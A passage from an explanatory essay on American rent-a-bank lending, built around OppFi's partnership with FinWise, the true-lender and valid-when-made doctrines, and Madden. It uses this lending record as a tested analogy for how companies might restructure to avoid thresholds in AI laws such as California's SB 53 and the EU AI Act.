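# Rent-a-Bank Lending and the True-Lender Doctrine as a Precedent for Regulatory Arbitrage in AI

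## What regulatory arbitrage is, in lending and in AI

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays the same. Rent-a-bank lending is an American example, in which a company that is not a bank uses a bank as the lender of record so that the interest limit in the borrower's state does not apply. Critics gave the arrangement that name, and the industry calls it a "bank partnership". Courts responded with the true-lender doctrine, under which a judge looks for the party that really made the loan, whatever name is on the contract. New laws on advanced AI apply to some companies and not others, and may encourage similar arbitrage.

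In March 2024 Corey Fratus of Wheaton, Illinois, was behind on his bills after a run of medical expenses, and he borrowed $4,000 online through Opportunity Financial, LLC (OppFi), a Chicago company, at 159.56% interest a year. Illinois caps consumer loans at 36%, but the lender on paper was Capital Community Bank of Utah. When Fratus asked for a lawful rate, a manager told him that Utah law applied to the loan. This account comes from Fratus's class-action complaint, *Fratus v. Opportunity Financial, LLC* (2024). The complaint also quotes OppFi's 2022 annual report, which describes the same division of labour, with the bank funding the loan and OppFi finding the customer and handling much of the rest.

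A sample $3,000 OppFi loan at 160% takes twelve monthly payments of $514.60, or $6,175.20 in all, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group for borrowers. At 36%, the same loan would take twelve payments of about $301, or roughly $3,617.

### Usury caps, bank charters and preemption

A usury cap is a legal limit on the interest rate a lender may charge. Fratus's lawyers point out that all thirteen original states replaced the English usury statutes with their own between 1641 and 1791, with limits of 5% to 8%. According to NCLC, at least 45 states and the District of Columbia now cap rates on at least some instalment loans, which borrowers repay in regular fixed amounts. The cap is 36% in Illinois and 24% in the District, and California has applied a 36% cap to loans between $2,500 and $10,000 since 2020.

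Whether rate caps help poor borrowers is disputed. OppFi says its customers have no collateral and often default, so nobody can lend to them profitably at low rates, and a ban would push them towards illegal lenders. But Stifler (2021) told the US Senate's banking committee that places with caps had not reported any black-market lending. American Banker's *Fintechs hate 36% loan rate caps. Do they have a point?* cites an analysis in which Illinois's cap cut the number of loans to subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records, by 44%. Both sides would expect such a drop, so the figure doesn't show whether borrowers ended up better off. *Lost Opportunities* (Barkley-Denney, Kushner and Wang, 2026), a study for the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against high-rate loans, reports that OppFi wrote off debts equal to 51.4% of its average receivables, the money its borrowers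 owe. The study argues that a triple-digit rate lets a lender profit even when many customers cannot repay.

A cap does not bind every lender equally. A bank has a charter, a state or federal licence that gives it legal privileges, including the right to take deposits. In return, regulators examine its books. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and Utah's banking department supervise FinWise Bank, another of OppFi's Utah partners. A nonbank lender such as OppFi has no charter. It raises money from investors and other lenders, and when it lends in its own name it must obey the lending law of each state where it does business.

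Both the states and the federal government make banking law, and where the two conflict, federal law prevails (preemption). Preemption favours banks on interest rates. A federal statute lets insured state-chartered banks charge borrowers in other states the rates their home state allows (rate exportation), and national banks have a similar right. Utah sets no substantive limit on interest, so a Utah bank may lend to someone in Illinois at 160%, while a Chicago company may not do so in its own name.

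The rationale for the exemption is contested. *Rent-A-Bank*, by the law professor Adam Levitin (2021), describes American regulation as treating supervision of a bank's financial soundness as a substitute for consumer protection law. That substitution makes some sense when the bank does the lending, but less when a company that no bank examiner licensed claims the exemption through a contract. OppFi replies that the FDIC and Utah's regulator both know about its programme with FinWise and have never raised a usury concern.

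A lender could also acquire its own bank charter. By July 2026 OppFi had applied for approval to buy a national bank, and NCLC warned that the purchase would let it charge its usual rates in all fifty states. OppFi was already lending through three partner banks, so its application suggests that the exemption is valuable.

### Regulatory arbitrage

The standard account is law professor Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010; abstract on TaxProf Blog, 2010), which defines the practice as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". In his example, Delaware would be the best place for a company to incorporate for corporate governance, but the company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business. This is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds what the company loses by being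 under less suitable corporate law. Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) builds on the same gap and compares regulatory arbitrage with financial arbitrage, in which a trader profits because one thing has two prices.

OppFi's lending fits the definition closely, partly by the company's own description. Its annual report for 2022 called the economic differences between loans through partner banks and loans in its own name "immaterial". The company said it shifted to partner banks because federal law lets them lend nationally, which also simplifies compliance. Partner banks accounted for 91% of its net lending in 2021 and 95% in 2022. In *Michael v. OppFi* (2022), a Texas borrower alleged that the company sold one product, at 160% and under one brand, and named itself as lender where that rate was legal and a Utah bank where it was not. A federal court dismissed the suit in January 2023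 (Shah, Dhaliwal and Davidson, *FinTech Prevails in Texas "True Lender" Challenge*), so the allegation never went to trial.

The argument against calling these deals "arbitrage" is that the word assumes the point in dispute. If the bank makes the credit decisions, puts up its own money and keeps part of the risk, its presence changes the substance of the deal as well as the label. OppFi argued along these lines in California, where the bank, FinWise, kept a 5% interest in what borrowers owed on each loan and collected fees of over $1 million a year, according to a declaration before the court. Most of the litigation is about how much a bank must do before the substance changes.

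Pollman (2019), drawing on the work of Annelise Riles, distinguishes two kinds of regulatory arbitrage in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between places. Before Europe's data protection law took effect, for example, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences between legal labels within one place, as when Uber and similar platforms structure their businesses so that their drivers do not count as employees. A rent-a-bank loan combines the two, because the lender needs a partner that is legally a bank and is based in the right state.

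Gaps of this kind are common, but companies leave many of them unexploited. Pollman, in a 2019 Oxford Law Blogs post, lists the constraints that Fleischer identified: the law itself, the cost of negotiating and enforcing the necessary contracts, professional norms, ethics and politics. She adds the loss of public goodwill and the fact that laws come in bundles. A firm that moves to escape one statute becomes subject to the rest of the new jurisdiction's law, and may leave behind investors and skilled staff it needs. These constraints are weak in lending. OppFi got the benefit of Utah's interest law through a contract with a bank, without leaving Chicago.

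### Avoidance, avoision and evasion

Legal writers distinguish lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion, and call the cases in between avoision. A lender that offers 160% loans only in states that permit them, and stays out of Illinois, avoids the Illinois cap of 36%. Nobody in Illinois pays that lender more than the cap, which is what the legislature wanted.

Evasion is breaking the law and disguising the violation. In *Janisse v. Winston Investment Co.*, a 1957 California case, the trial court found that the lender named on paper was a dummy, that the defendants had actually lent the money, and that a "discount" on the loan was really interest. On those facts, the loan was plainly usurious.

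Avoision is conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Pollman credits the word to the legal scholar Leo Katz, who used it for cases where it is unclear whether conduct is avoidance or evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) define it more narrowly as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent, and is profitable. In one of their examples, when the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

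Rent-a-bank lending belongs provisionally in this middle category because its legal status depends on the court and the facts. Levitin called its validity "the most bitterly contested legal question in consumer finance". OppFi, for example, has had different results in different cases with much the same business model. It settled with the District of Columbia, paying $2 million and agreeing to stop lending above the District's cap. In July 2025 a federal court in Illinois sent another borrower's suit to private arbitration, according to Midpage's summary of *Williams v. Opportunity Financial, LLC* (2025). In May 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, in *Opportunity Financial, LLC v. Hewlett* (2026), gave OppFi judgment without a trial against California's financial regulator, which had sought at least $100 million in penalties. The judge held that the regulator had no evidence to present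 at a trial that FinWise was a mere dummy.

### Three conditions

Rent-a-bank arbitrage depends on three conditions. Some party must be exempt from the rule or lightly regulated. The activity must be divisible among several parties. And which rule applies must depend on a party's identity, so that changing the party changes the rule that applies even though the activity stays the same.

OppFi relies on FinWise, a Utah bank, for its exemption from state interest rate caps. If Congress imposed a single national cap on banks and nonbanks, OppFi would gain nothing from the partnership, at least on loans above that cap. Senator Reed has proposed such a law with a 36% cap, according to NCLC's *OppFi's Acquisition of BNC Bank Would Circumvent Interest Rate Limits*.

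Levitin points out that the regulatory system assumes that one company handles a whole transaction, as a bank once did when it took the application, lent the money and waited for repayment. Consumer lending has more recently been divided into marketing, underwriting (deciding who gets a loan and on what terms), funding, servicing (collecting the payments) and bearing the risk of default, and unrelated companies often do the separate parts. A bank can therefore contribute its name, its approval and a few days' funding, and leave most of the remaining work and most of the profit to a nonbank.

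The last condition explains why the two sides, who agree that OppFi's rates exceed the caps, argue almost entirely over who the lender is. Federal law prevents Illinois from applying its cap to a loan made by an out-of-state bank, however high the rate. The state can still try to show that the bank did not make the loan, or define "lender" broadly enough to include the company behind the loan.

### The AI side of the comparison

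California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company that trains the model is its developer. Other companies build products on it or use it in their work. The European Union's AI Act calls a party that uses an AI system professionally a deployer, and it places the heaviest duties on the provider, which puts a system or model on the market under its own name.

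These laws use computing power, revenue, role and location to determine whom they cover. The EU sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. SB 53 reserves its fullest obligations for developers that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million the year before. The EU act also distinguishes providers from deployers, and it reaches companies abroad if people in the Union use what their systems produce.

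A company could in principle arrange its business around any of these lines. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might distil a model below the computing threshold from a larger one above it, or that a firm might put a human decision-maker outside Europe between an AI system and the Europeans its output affects. They note that estimates of the cost of bringing some systems into compliance run as high as €400,000, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so firms have reason to look for a cheaper route that stays within the letter of the act. As of 2025, however, they found little documentation of anyone doing this in response to the AI Act, and relied mostly on precedents from other fields. The lending record, by contrast, contains real loans, contracts and judgments.

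The comparison between lenders and AI developers is therefore an analogy to be tested, and it could fail in several places, most obviously over the exempt party. No AI company holds anything quite like a bank charter, with its federal right to disregard other states' limits. A startup may fall below a revenue threshold, but it would still need the means to train a frontier model, or a partner willing to train one for it. A bank can be the exempt party in lending without comparable resources. Capital Community Bank reported net operating income of less than $7 million, according to Fratus's complaint, yet it could put its name on the loans of a company with $457 million in receivables.

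The analogy is also weaker where a rule applies to the model itself. If a law covers every model above a computing threshold and continues to apply when the model changes hands, a developer cannot avoid the law by having a partner release the model. Rules that depend on a company's revenue or role are closer to the lending case, because a company can find a partner whose revenue or role is different.

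Enforcement also differs. A borrower paying 160% interest can see the rate and has both a contract and a reason to sue. People using an AI model have no comparable number to show them that its developer skipped a required safety test, and the people the model might injure may never have dealt with the developer.

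## How a bank carries its home state's interest rate to other states and to buyers of its loans

Section 85 of the National Bank Act, which Congress passed in 1864, lets a national bank (one with a federal charter) charge the interest allowed by the laws of the state "where the bank is located" on any loan. If one percentage point above a Federal Reserve lending rate is higher, the bank may charge that instead. Neither limit depends on where the borrower lives, so the bank can charge its home state's rates to borrowers in other states.

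Congress was then building a national currency and banking system, and it favoured the banks that joined. *The True Lender Doctrine* (Hannon, 2018) reports that Congress taxed the notes of state-chartered banks at 10% to push them into taking federal charters. The Supreme Court also read the act as favouring national banks, which it called "National favorites". Missouri let other lenders charge more than banks could, and in the 1870s the Court held that a national bank there could charge as much as any other lender in the state.

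*Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis v. First of Omaha Service Corp* (1978) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on lending across state lines. The First National Bank of Omaha, a Nebraska bank, was signing up Minnesota residents for its BankAmericard credit card (later renamed Visa). Nebraska allowed interest of 18% a year on the first $999.99 of a balance and 12% above that. Minnesota allowed only 12%, but let banks make up some of the difference with an annual fee of up to $15. Marquette, a Minneapolis bank that charged a $10 fee, sued because it was losing customers to the Nebraska card.

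Minnesota argued that a bank should count as located in Minnesota if it systematically solicited the state's residents to use its cards with Minnesota merchants. Justice William Brennan, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this argument. The bank's charter placed it in Nebraska, where it also assessed applicants, issued the cards, honoured the sales slips and received the payments. Minnesotans had always been free to travel to Nebraska to borrow, and borrowing by mail only saved them the trip. Brennan reasoned that if a bank's location depended on where each customer used the card, no bank could be certain which state's limit applied to it.

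Marquette also argued that Congress in 1864 had thought of banks as local businesses and did not intend them to undercut another state's law. Brennan answered that interstate loans were already common by then, so Congress could hardly have overlooked them. The House had first passed a uniform 7% ceiling for all national banks, which would have left no difference between state rate limits for them to exploit. Brennan accepted that the "exportation" of interest rates could weaken state usury laws, but left any remedy to Congress.

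Later lenders needed to know whether a nonbank could share in the bank's privilege, either by taking part in the lending or by buying the loans, but *Marquette* left that question open. The Omaha bank's subsidiary recruited merchants and banks for a fee and extended no credit itself. It did take over delinquent accounts and collect interest on them, but nobody alleged that it was lending in violation of Minnesota's law, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide how the National Bank Act would apply if it had been.

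### State banks, fees and the states that dropped their caps

*Marquette* applied only to national banks. In 1980 Congress gave state-chartered banks a matching right in the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act (DIDMCA), which added section 27 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *State-chartered insured depository institutions and insured branches of foreign banks*, has the stated purpose of preventing discrimination against those institutions on interest rates. It lets an insured state bank charge the federal rate or its home state's rate "notwithstanding any State constitution or statute", although states may opt out. OppFi's loans through FinWise in California depend on this section.

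The Supreme Court extended the privilege to fees in *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996). Barbara Smiley, a Californian, objected to late fees that Citibank's South Dakota bank charged on her credit card. South Dakota allowed the fees, but she said California did not. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency that charters national banks (the OCC), had by then issued a regulation that counted late fees as "interest" under section 85. The justices unanimously deferred to that reading, so a bank could export its fees along with its rate. Without this ruling, a borrower's state could have regulated much of the price of a credit card by treating late fees, annual fees and over-limit fees as something other than interest.

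States now had a reason to repeal their caps, because a state that did so could gain bank offices and jobs while most of the borrowers paying the higher rates lived and voted elsewhere. South Dakota lifted its cap in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York the next year. Delaware passed a law to attract banks in 1981. Many banks that do a great deal of consumer lending are in states such as South Dakota and Utah for this reason, according to *How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending?* (Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire, 2017), which lists six states with no statutory limit on interest rates. New York could keep its 16% cap but could no longer apply it to out-of-state banks lending to its residents.

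### Whether the rate survives a sale

Banks often sell the loans they make. They sell unpaid card balances to debt collectors, and they sell other loans to funds or bundle them into securities for investors. If only a bank may collect 27% from a New Yorker, the loan is worth less to a buyer that is not a bank.

Lenders rely on the "valid when made" rule, under which a loan that was lawful at origination stays lawful no matter who buys it. The usual authority is *Nichols v. Fearson* (1833), in which the Supreme Court held that a later transaction did not make a contract usurious if it was free of usury at the start. Hannon cites two appeals courts that reasoned similarly. One held in 1981 that a note's lawful character should not change "when the note changes hands". The other, in *Krispin v. May Department Stores* (2000), focused on the bank that had issued a credit card rather than the department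 store that had bought the debts.

*Nichols* is weaker support than its age suggests. It came 31 years before the National Bank Act, so the justices could not have been deciding whether a federal exemption passes to a loan's buyer. In an ordinary usury case, anyone could lawfully have made the loan, and the rule protects it against a later change of circumstances, but a 27% bank loan to a New Yorker is lawful only because of who made it.

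*Madden v. Midland Funding* (2015) depended on this difference. Saliha Madden, of New York, defaulted on a credit card debt owed to a national bank in Delaware, which sold the debt to Midland, a debt collector. Midland demanded the balance with interest at 27%, the rate in her card agreement. New York has a civil cap of 16% and makes it a crime to charge more than 25%. The trial court ruled for Midland, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed. The National Bank Act displaces a state law that would "significantly interfere" with a national bank's powers, and the judges held that applying New York's cap to a debt collector would not do so. They distinguished *Krispin* because the bank in that case had kept the customers' accounts and sold only the debts.

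Midland asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, said the Second Circuit was wrong but advised the justices to wait because Midland might still win on other grounds. The Court declined the case in June 2016. The trial court then found that the 25% criminal cap applied to defaulted debts, and the parties settled in 2019.

### What Madden did to lending

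The ruling surprised lenders and bound courts in only three states, so economists could compare those states with the rest of the country. Honigsberg and colleagues studied nearly 950,000 loans, worth about $12 billion, that three large online platforms arranged in 2015. On these platforms, a bank issues each loan and promptly sells it to investors, who therefore depend on the valid-when-made doctrine. The study compared changes in New York and Connecticut, where a usurious loan is void and the borrower may owe nothing, with changes elsewhere. It excluded Vermont, where a lender loses only the excess interest and some costs.

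Lending above 16% grew in both groups after the ruling because the market was expanding and the later period was longer. The number of these loans rose 125% outside the Second Circuit, from 124,340 to 280,313, but only 65% in New York and Connecticut, from 7,537 to 12,425. Growth of 125% would have given the two states about 17,000 loans, so their actual total was roughly a quarter below that. Loans at 16% or less grew by almost the same proportion in both groups (97% and 95%), so a general slump in the two states is unlikely to explain the gap.

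The loss fell on people with poor credit. FICO scores, the standard American credit rating, run from 300 to 850. Among borrowers below 625, new loans in New York and Connecticut fell to 52% of their earlier number, while elsewhere they more than doubled. After July 2015 the platforms made no loans in the two states to anyone scoring under 640. Those who still got loans received about $400 less than expected. The cap led lenders to turn risky customers away, and the study found no sign that the platforms cut the rate they charged a borrower of given credit quality.

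Investors also marked down debts that the ruling put in doubt. Honigsberg and colleagues studied notes backed by loans with interest rates above 16%. When the borrowers lived in the two states and were already behind on their payments, the discount on the notes grew by about a tenth of its average size, although this result disappeared in a comparison with states that have no rate caps. The discount barely changed for borrowers who were up to date. Investors did not expect people to stop paying merely because the law might excuse them, and the study found no consistent evidence that anyone did.

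This is good evidence that a court can reduce high-rate lending quickly by refusing to let the bank's privilege pass to a buyer. It is weaker evidence on whether borrowers were worse off, because the data cover only the three platforms, and some rejected borrowers may have used credit cards instead, perhaps at higher rates. The study period also ends in December 2015, when the Supreme Court might still have reversed the ruling, so the study measures the response to that uncertainty as well as to the cap. Lenders soon began to adapt. In February 2016 LendingClub, one of the largest platforms, had its bank keep a small stake in each loan so that LendingClub could argue *Madden* did not apply.

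*Federal Interest Rate Authority* (Danisewicz and Elard, 2020), a submission to the FDIC, measured hardship more directly than earlier work by comparing personal bankruptcy filings in New York and Connecticut with filings elsewhere. After *Madden*, filings rose 8% more in the two states, while the number of loans from LendingClub and Prosper, another large platform, fell 13.4% and their volume fell 10%. Low-income households had the deepest cut in lending and the largest rise in bankruptcies, and the highest-income group had no cut or rise. Bank card, car and student lending did not change, and the paper found no shift to payday lenders that could account for the rise in bankruptcies. The published version, *The real effects of financial technology* (Danisewicz and Elard, 2023), found that bankruptcies rose most among low-income households and in places that lost the most loans for medical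 bills.

The pattern across income groups supports a causal reading, since a shock to all of New York would be unlikely to match the cut in online lending so closely. The size of the effect is harder to accept. Americans filed about 750,000 consumer bankruptcies a year by the end of 2017. New York and Connecticut have about 7% of the population, so at the national rate an 8% rise would mean about 4,200 more filings a year. The three platforms in the earlier study made about 70,000 loans in the two states in 2015, so a 13.4% cut would be about 9,400 loans. These rough figures imply one extra bankruptcy for every two or three loans not made.

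By contrast, Wang and Overby (2022), in *How Does Online Lending Influence Bankruptcy Filings?*, used the different dates on which states approved LendingClub to show that bankruptcy filings rose after a state let the platform in. An online loan can replace expensive card debt or cover a medical bill, but it can also lead a borrower into more debt than they can repay. Both findings could hold if the borrowers who lost access to loans because of *Madden* differed from those who joined when LendingClub first arrived, though neither study establishes that. It is therefore uncertain whether closing the loophole raises or lowers bankruptcy filings.

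The loans in these studies also differ greatly from OppFi's. The average rate in the platform data was 18%, the highest was 66%, and the average borrower had a FICO score of 684, close to the national average. Losing an 18% loan that would have paid off a credit card plausibly harms a borrower, but neither *Madden* study can show whether losing a 160% loan does.

### The case for and against valid when made

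The best argument for the rule is that the right to make a loan is worth little without the right to sell it. The National Association of Industrial Bankers (2020), which represents state-chartered industrial banks, told the FDIC that a bank's power to lend includes the power to assign the loan. A bank that sells its loans gets its money back and can lend again. If the rate falls to 16% on sale, buyers will pay less for the loan, and a law aimed at the buyer will in practice limit the rate the bank can charge. Buyers of securities made from thousands of loans would also need to check the law of every borrower's state. The borrower agreed to the rate and pays no more after the sale. Brookings' *Can fintech increase lending?* calls *Madden* simply incorrect and treats it as an obstacle to affordable credit.

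On the other hand, a debt collector or hedge fund that buys a loan accepts none of the supervision that comes with a bank charter. Sections 85 and 27 describe what a bank may charge, and neither mentions a buyer. If the buyer cannot charge the bank's rate, the bank gets a lower price for the loan, but sellers of other assets also get less when the buyer lacks a licence that the seller had. The bank can still keep the loan or sell it to another bank. If the rate always passes to the buyer, a bank can in effect sell its legal exemption. A nonbank could then arrange for a bank to make loans, agree in advance to buy them, and collect interest at the bank's rate for years after the bank's involvement ended.

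The case for letting a loan's buyer keep the bank's rate depends on how closely the bank was involved before the sale. It is strongest when a national bank lends to its own customer for years and then sells the bad debt, as in *Madden*, because the bank has plainly used its own power to lend. It is weakest when the bank holds a loan for two days for a company that found the customer and set the terms. Yet *Madden* ruled against the buyer even on the stronger facts, which is why Hannon, who shares the court's wish to limit exportation, calls its approach blunt and prefers to ask who really made the loan. Levitin would presume that a bank's privileges do not pass to the buyer, and would add a rule against evasion to catch deals that use derivatives in place of an outright sale.

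### The 2020 rules and the end of Chevron deference

The House passed a bill to overturn *Madden*, but the Senate did not. The OCC and FDIC then issued their own rules in the summer of 2020. Under the OCC's rule, interest permissible under section 85 stays permissible after a national bank transfers the loan. Under the FDIC's rule for state banks, 12 C.F.R. 331.4(e), whether interest is permissible under section 27 is "determined as of the date the loan was made". Interest that was permissible on that date is not affected by a later change in state law or by "the sale, assignment, or other transfer of the loan ...".

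California, New York, Illinois and other states sued, arguing that the agencies had extended a bank privilege to companies Congress never meant to have it. In February 2022 Judge Jeffrey White, of the federal court in northern California, upheld both rules. He applied *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Neither section 85 nor section 27 settles what happens to a loan's interest rate when the bank sells it, and he found the agencies' answer reasonable without having to decide whether it was the best.

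The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's reasoning. Earlier decisions made under *Chevron* keep their force as precedent, so *Smiley*, a Supreme Court decision, is secure. Judge White's rulings do not bind other judges because they came from a trial court.

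The rules are still in force, but they now protect loan buyers less, particularly in New York. A trial judge there has to follow the Second Circuit, and under the older case law an agency could displace an appeals court's reading of an ambiguous statute only because courts then owed the agency deference. A New York borrower could now argue that *Madden* controls despite the agencies' rules. The buyer of the loan would reply that the agencies read the statute correctly, with or without deference, and could point out that the government had called *Madden* wrong as early as 2016. A court could reasonably rule for either side, and an investor buying above-cap loans to New Yorkers has to allow for that risk.

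Even a secure valid-when-made rule would protect only loans that a bank had actually made. The FDIC expressly left open who the true lender is, and the OCC addressed that question in a separate rule. The FDIC also warned that it would look unfavourably on companies that partner with a state bank solely to escape the lower rate limits of the states that license them.

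## How a rent-a-bank loan works, step by step

Whether a bank really made a loan depends largely on who did the work, who provided the money and who stood to lose it. OppFi's programme with FinWise in California is a good example because many of its terms became public through litigation.

OppFi has held a California lending licence since 2014, and in 2016 it was offering loans there above $2,500 at 160% in its own name. It began lending through FinWise in late 2017, a year when state legislators were trying to cap such loans. According to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Cross-Complaint* (2022), OppFi switched so it could keep charging those rates. The regulator and OppFi agree on most of the cash flows but disagree about who controlled the decisions. The Los Angeles County Superior Court sided with OppFi in May 2026, and the state has appealed.

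### From design to funding

The California loans typically ranged from $500 to $4,000, at rates between 59% and 160%. The average was 153% across more than 38,000 borrowers from 2020 to early 2022. OppFi has since raised its top rate, and by July 2026 it was offering $500 to $5,000 over 9 to 18 months, at 99% to 195% in most states, according to NCLC. It charges no origination or late fees, so interest is the only charge. OppFi owns the OppLoans brand and also uses it for other banks' loans in other states. The borrower signs a promissory note that names FinWise as the lender, and according to OppFi's evidence, FinWise has the final say on the rate and other terms. The regulator alleged that OppFi paid the programme's start-up costs and pays up to $10,000 a year of the bank's expenses.

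OppFi finds the customers. It runs the website, pays for search marketing, follow-up emails and referrals, and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on marketing. FinWise's website sends anyone who wants one of these loans to OppFi's, with a warning that they are leaving the bank's site. The bank's role is to approve the marketing material. An OppFi witness described FinWise reviewing a change of a word or two in the subject line of an email, and said it took about two months to get the bank's approvals for same-day funding.

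The applicant fills in a form on OppFi's site. OppFi pulls the credit report, checks the applicant's identity and runs the application through its own scoring model, which makes about 82% of decisions automatically. FinWise's software then checks the file against criteria the bank has approved and rejects it if it does not match. OppFi has told investors that its partner banks lend on "criteria provided by" OppFi, and the regulator took this as evidence that OppFi makes the credit decisions. OppFi answered that FinWise must approve every change to the criteria, which can take from a week to several months. Both descriptions can be true, because OppFi supplies the criteria and the bank can veto them. The two sides disagree about whether that veto amounts to making the decision.

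FinWise pays out the loan from its own account, usually by the next business day, and at that moment it bears all the risk. To limit the bank's exposure, OppWin, an OppFi subsidiary that buys the receivables, must keep a minimum amount of cash or other security in a collateral account for the bank's benefit. If the balance falls below the minimum, FinWise no longer has to lend. The collateral secures OppWin's promise to buy the receivables, and FinWise has never used it to fund loans. According to OppFi's evidence, the balance was almost always millions of dollars less than the amount the bank had to lend.

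### Sale, servicing and loss

FinWise holds each loan for a day or two and then sells most of the receivable to OppWin at face value. If OppWin buys 95% of the receivable on a $1,000 loan, it pays $950. FinWise keeps title to the loan and the remaining 5% of the receivable, although its share has been as low as 2%. For roughly the first 18 months, the contract let OppFi buy the entire receivable.

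The first monthly payment is due after the sale, so the borrower cannot miss a payment while the bank owns the whole loan. The bank's main risk in those few days is that OppWin will fail to complete the purchase, and the collateral account covers part of that risk. FinWise collects a fee based on the amount lent and a servicing fee, on top of its share of the payments.

OppFi services the loan. It collects the payments, answers borrowers' questions, changes the terms for people in difficulty and sends unpaid accounts to collection agencies. FinWise owns the servicing rights and supervises OppFi through weekly calls, quarterly tests and a monthly review of complaints.

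OppFi (2026) said in its 2025 results that it writes off loans once they are 90 days past due. The two companies share the loss in proportion to their holdings, so with a 95% share OppFi bears $95 of every $100 lost and FinWise bears $5. FinWise also carries legal risk as the named lender, because it answers to its regulators for the programme.

### A $1,000 loan at 160% and at 36%

Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in 12 equal monthly payments. Each payment is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−12), where P is the amount borrowed and r is the monthly rate. An annual rate of 160% is a monthly rate of 13.33%, and an annual rate of 36% is a monthly rate of 3%.

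| | 160%, with FinWise as lender | 36%, with OppFi lending in its own name |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $171.53 | $100.46 |
| Total repaid | $2,058 | $1,206 |
| Interest | $1,058 | $206 |
| OppFi's share of the interest | $1,005 | $206 |
| FinWise's share of the interest | $53 | none |

The borrower pays $853 more when the bank is the lender. OppFi gets $800 of that, before it pays the bank's fees, and FinWise gets $53.

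FinWise earns its $53 on the $50 it leaves in the loan, and it gets the other $950 back within days to lend again. It also earns fees. For comparison, Cross River Bank, a New Jersey bank that does similar work for other online lenders, charged 0.3% to 1% of each loan, or $3 to $10 on $1,000, according to *FinTech and Banks* (Elliehausen and Hannon, 2023), a Federal Reserve working paper. Such a bank profits mainly from volume. According to its parent company's filings, FinWise had one branch and made over 90% of its 2020 loans through partnerships, and almost half of its revenue that year came from partnership loans with rates above 36%.

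The early payments go mostly to interest. Of the first $171.53 payment, $133.33 is interest and $38.20 reduces the debt. After six payments the borrower has paid $1,029 and still owes $679. If the borrower defaults at that point, OppFi has collected $978 on a receivable that cost it $950. At 36%, a lender would need ten payments to get its $1,000 back.

### How the deals changed as the law caught up

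Lenders have changed the legal form of these deals several times, but the nonbank has kept most of the work and the profit. In the 1990s the nonbanks were storefront payday lenders that used banks to get around restrictive state laws. They made small loans due in full on the borrower's next payday. A typical fee of $15 per $100 for two weeks amounts to an annual rate of 391%. Federal bank regulators later issued supervisory guidance discouraging banks from these partnerships.

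Online lenders adapted the model to larger instalment loans and bought the whole loan from the bank, a practice that the *Madden* decision made risky. In 2019 WebBank, of Utah, held LendingClub's loans for two business days, then sold them to LendingClub at face value plus accrued interest. Cross River, another bank, kept 5% to 10% of each month's loans and held the rest for six to nine months.

Selling only the receivable partly solves that problem. The bank keeps title to the loan and the buyer gets a right to money, much as in *Krispin*, so OppFi can argue that the bank still owns every loan. The economics barely change, because 95% of the profit and loss still moves to OppFi within days. The California regulator also argued that the bank's title was weak because OppFi's financiers could force FinWise to hand it over, but the court rejected this argument as hypothetical.

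The bank can also transfer the risk to the nonbank without selling the loan, by using a derivative, a side contract whose payments depend on how the loan performs. The bank keeps the whole loan, and the nonbank agrees to cover most of any loss in return for most of the interest. On the $1,000 loan above, the bank would collect $1,058, pass on up to $1,005 and recover 95% of any default from its partner. The bank's own money would stay in the loan for the full year, so it would want to keep more of the interest than FinWise does. *Madden* would not apply to this deal, because no nonbank buys the debt.

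A lender that buys a bank needs no partner. OppFi (2026) announced in April that it had agreed to acquire BNC National Bank and its parent for $130 million. On the $1,000 loan, OppFi would keep the $53 that otherwise goes to FinWise, along with the bank's fees. It could also lend outside the 39 states it now serves, which generally don't include states with a history of challenging bank partnerships. Enova, another high-cost lender, tried to buy Grasshopper Bank. *State AGs sound alarm over Enova, OppFi buying banks* (Berry, 2026) reports that twenty state attorneys general opposed both purchases as attempts to dodge state interest-rate caps.

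Enova gave up its bid for a national bank in September 2026. OppFi withdrew its applications to the regulators but said that its merger agreement with BNCCORP remains in force, according to secwatch.observer's *OppFi withdraws OCC, Fed, FDIC applications for BNCCORP deal* (2026). Rouzer (2026) may therefore have been premature in announcing on 3 November, in *OppFi Becomes Second Predatory Lender to Abandon National Bank Bid*, that OppFi had also given up.

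### Do the partnerships widen access to credit?

The industry's main defence is that partnerships reach people whom other lenders turn away. Elliehausen and Hannon tested a version of this claim with loan offers sent by post between 2010 and 2019. Mintel, a market research firm, collects the offers received by about 2,500 consumers a month and weights the results to represent all American adults. The two economists sorted the offers by type of lender, the consumer's credit score and whether the state had a high or low rate ceiling, and controlled for age, income and other characteristics.

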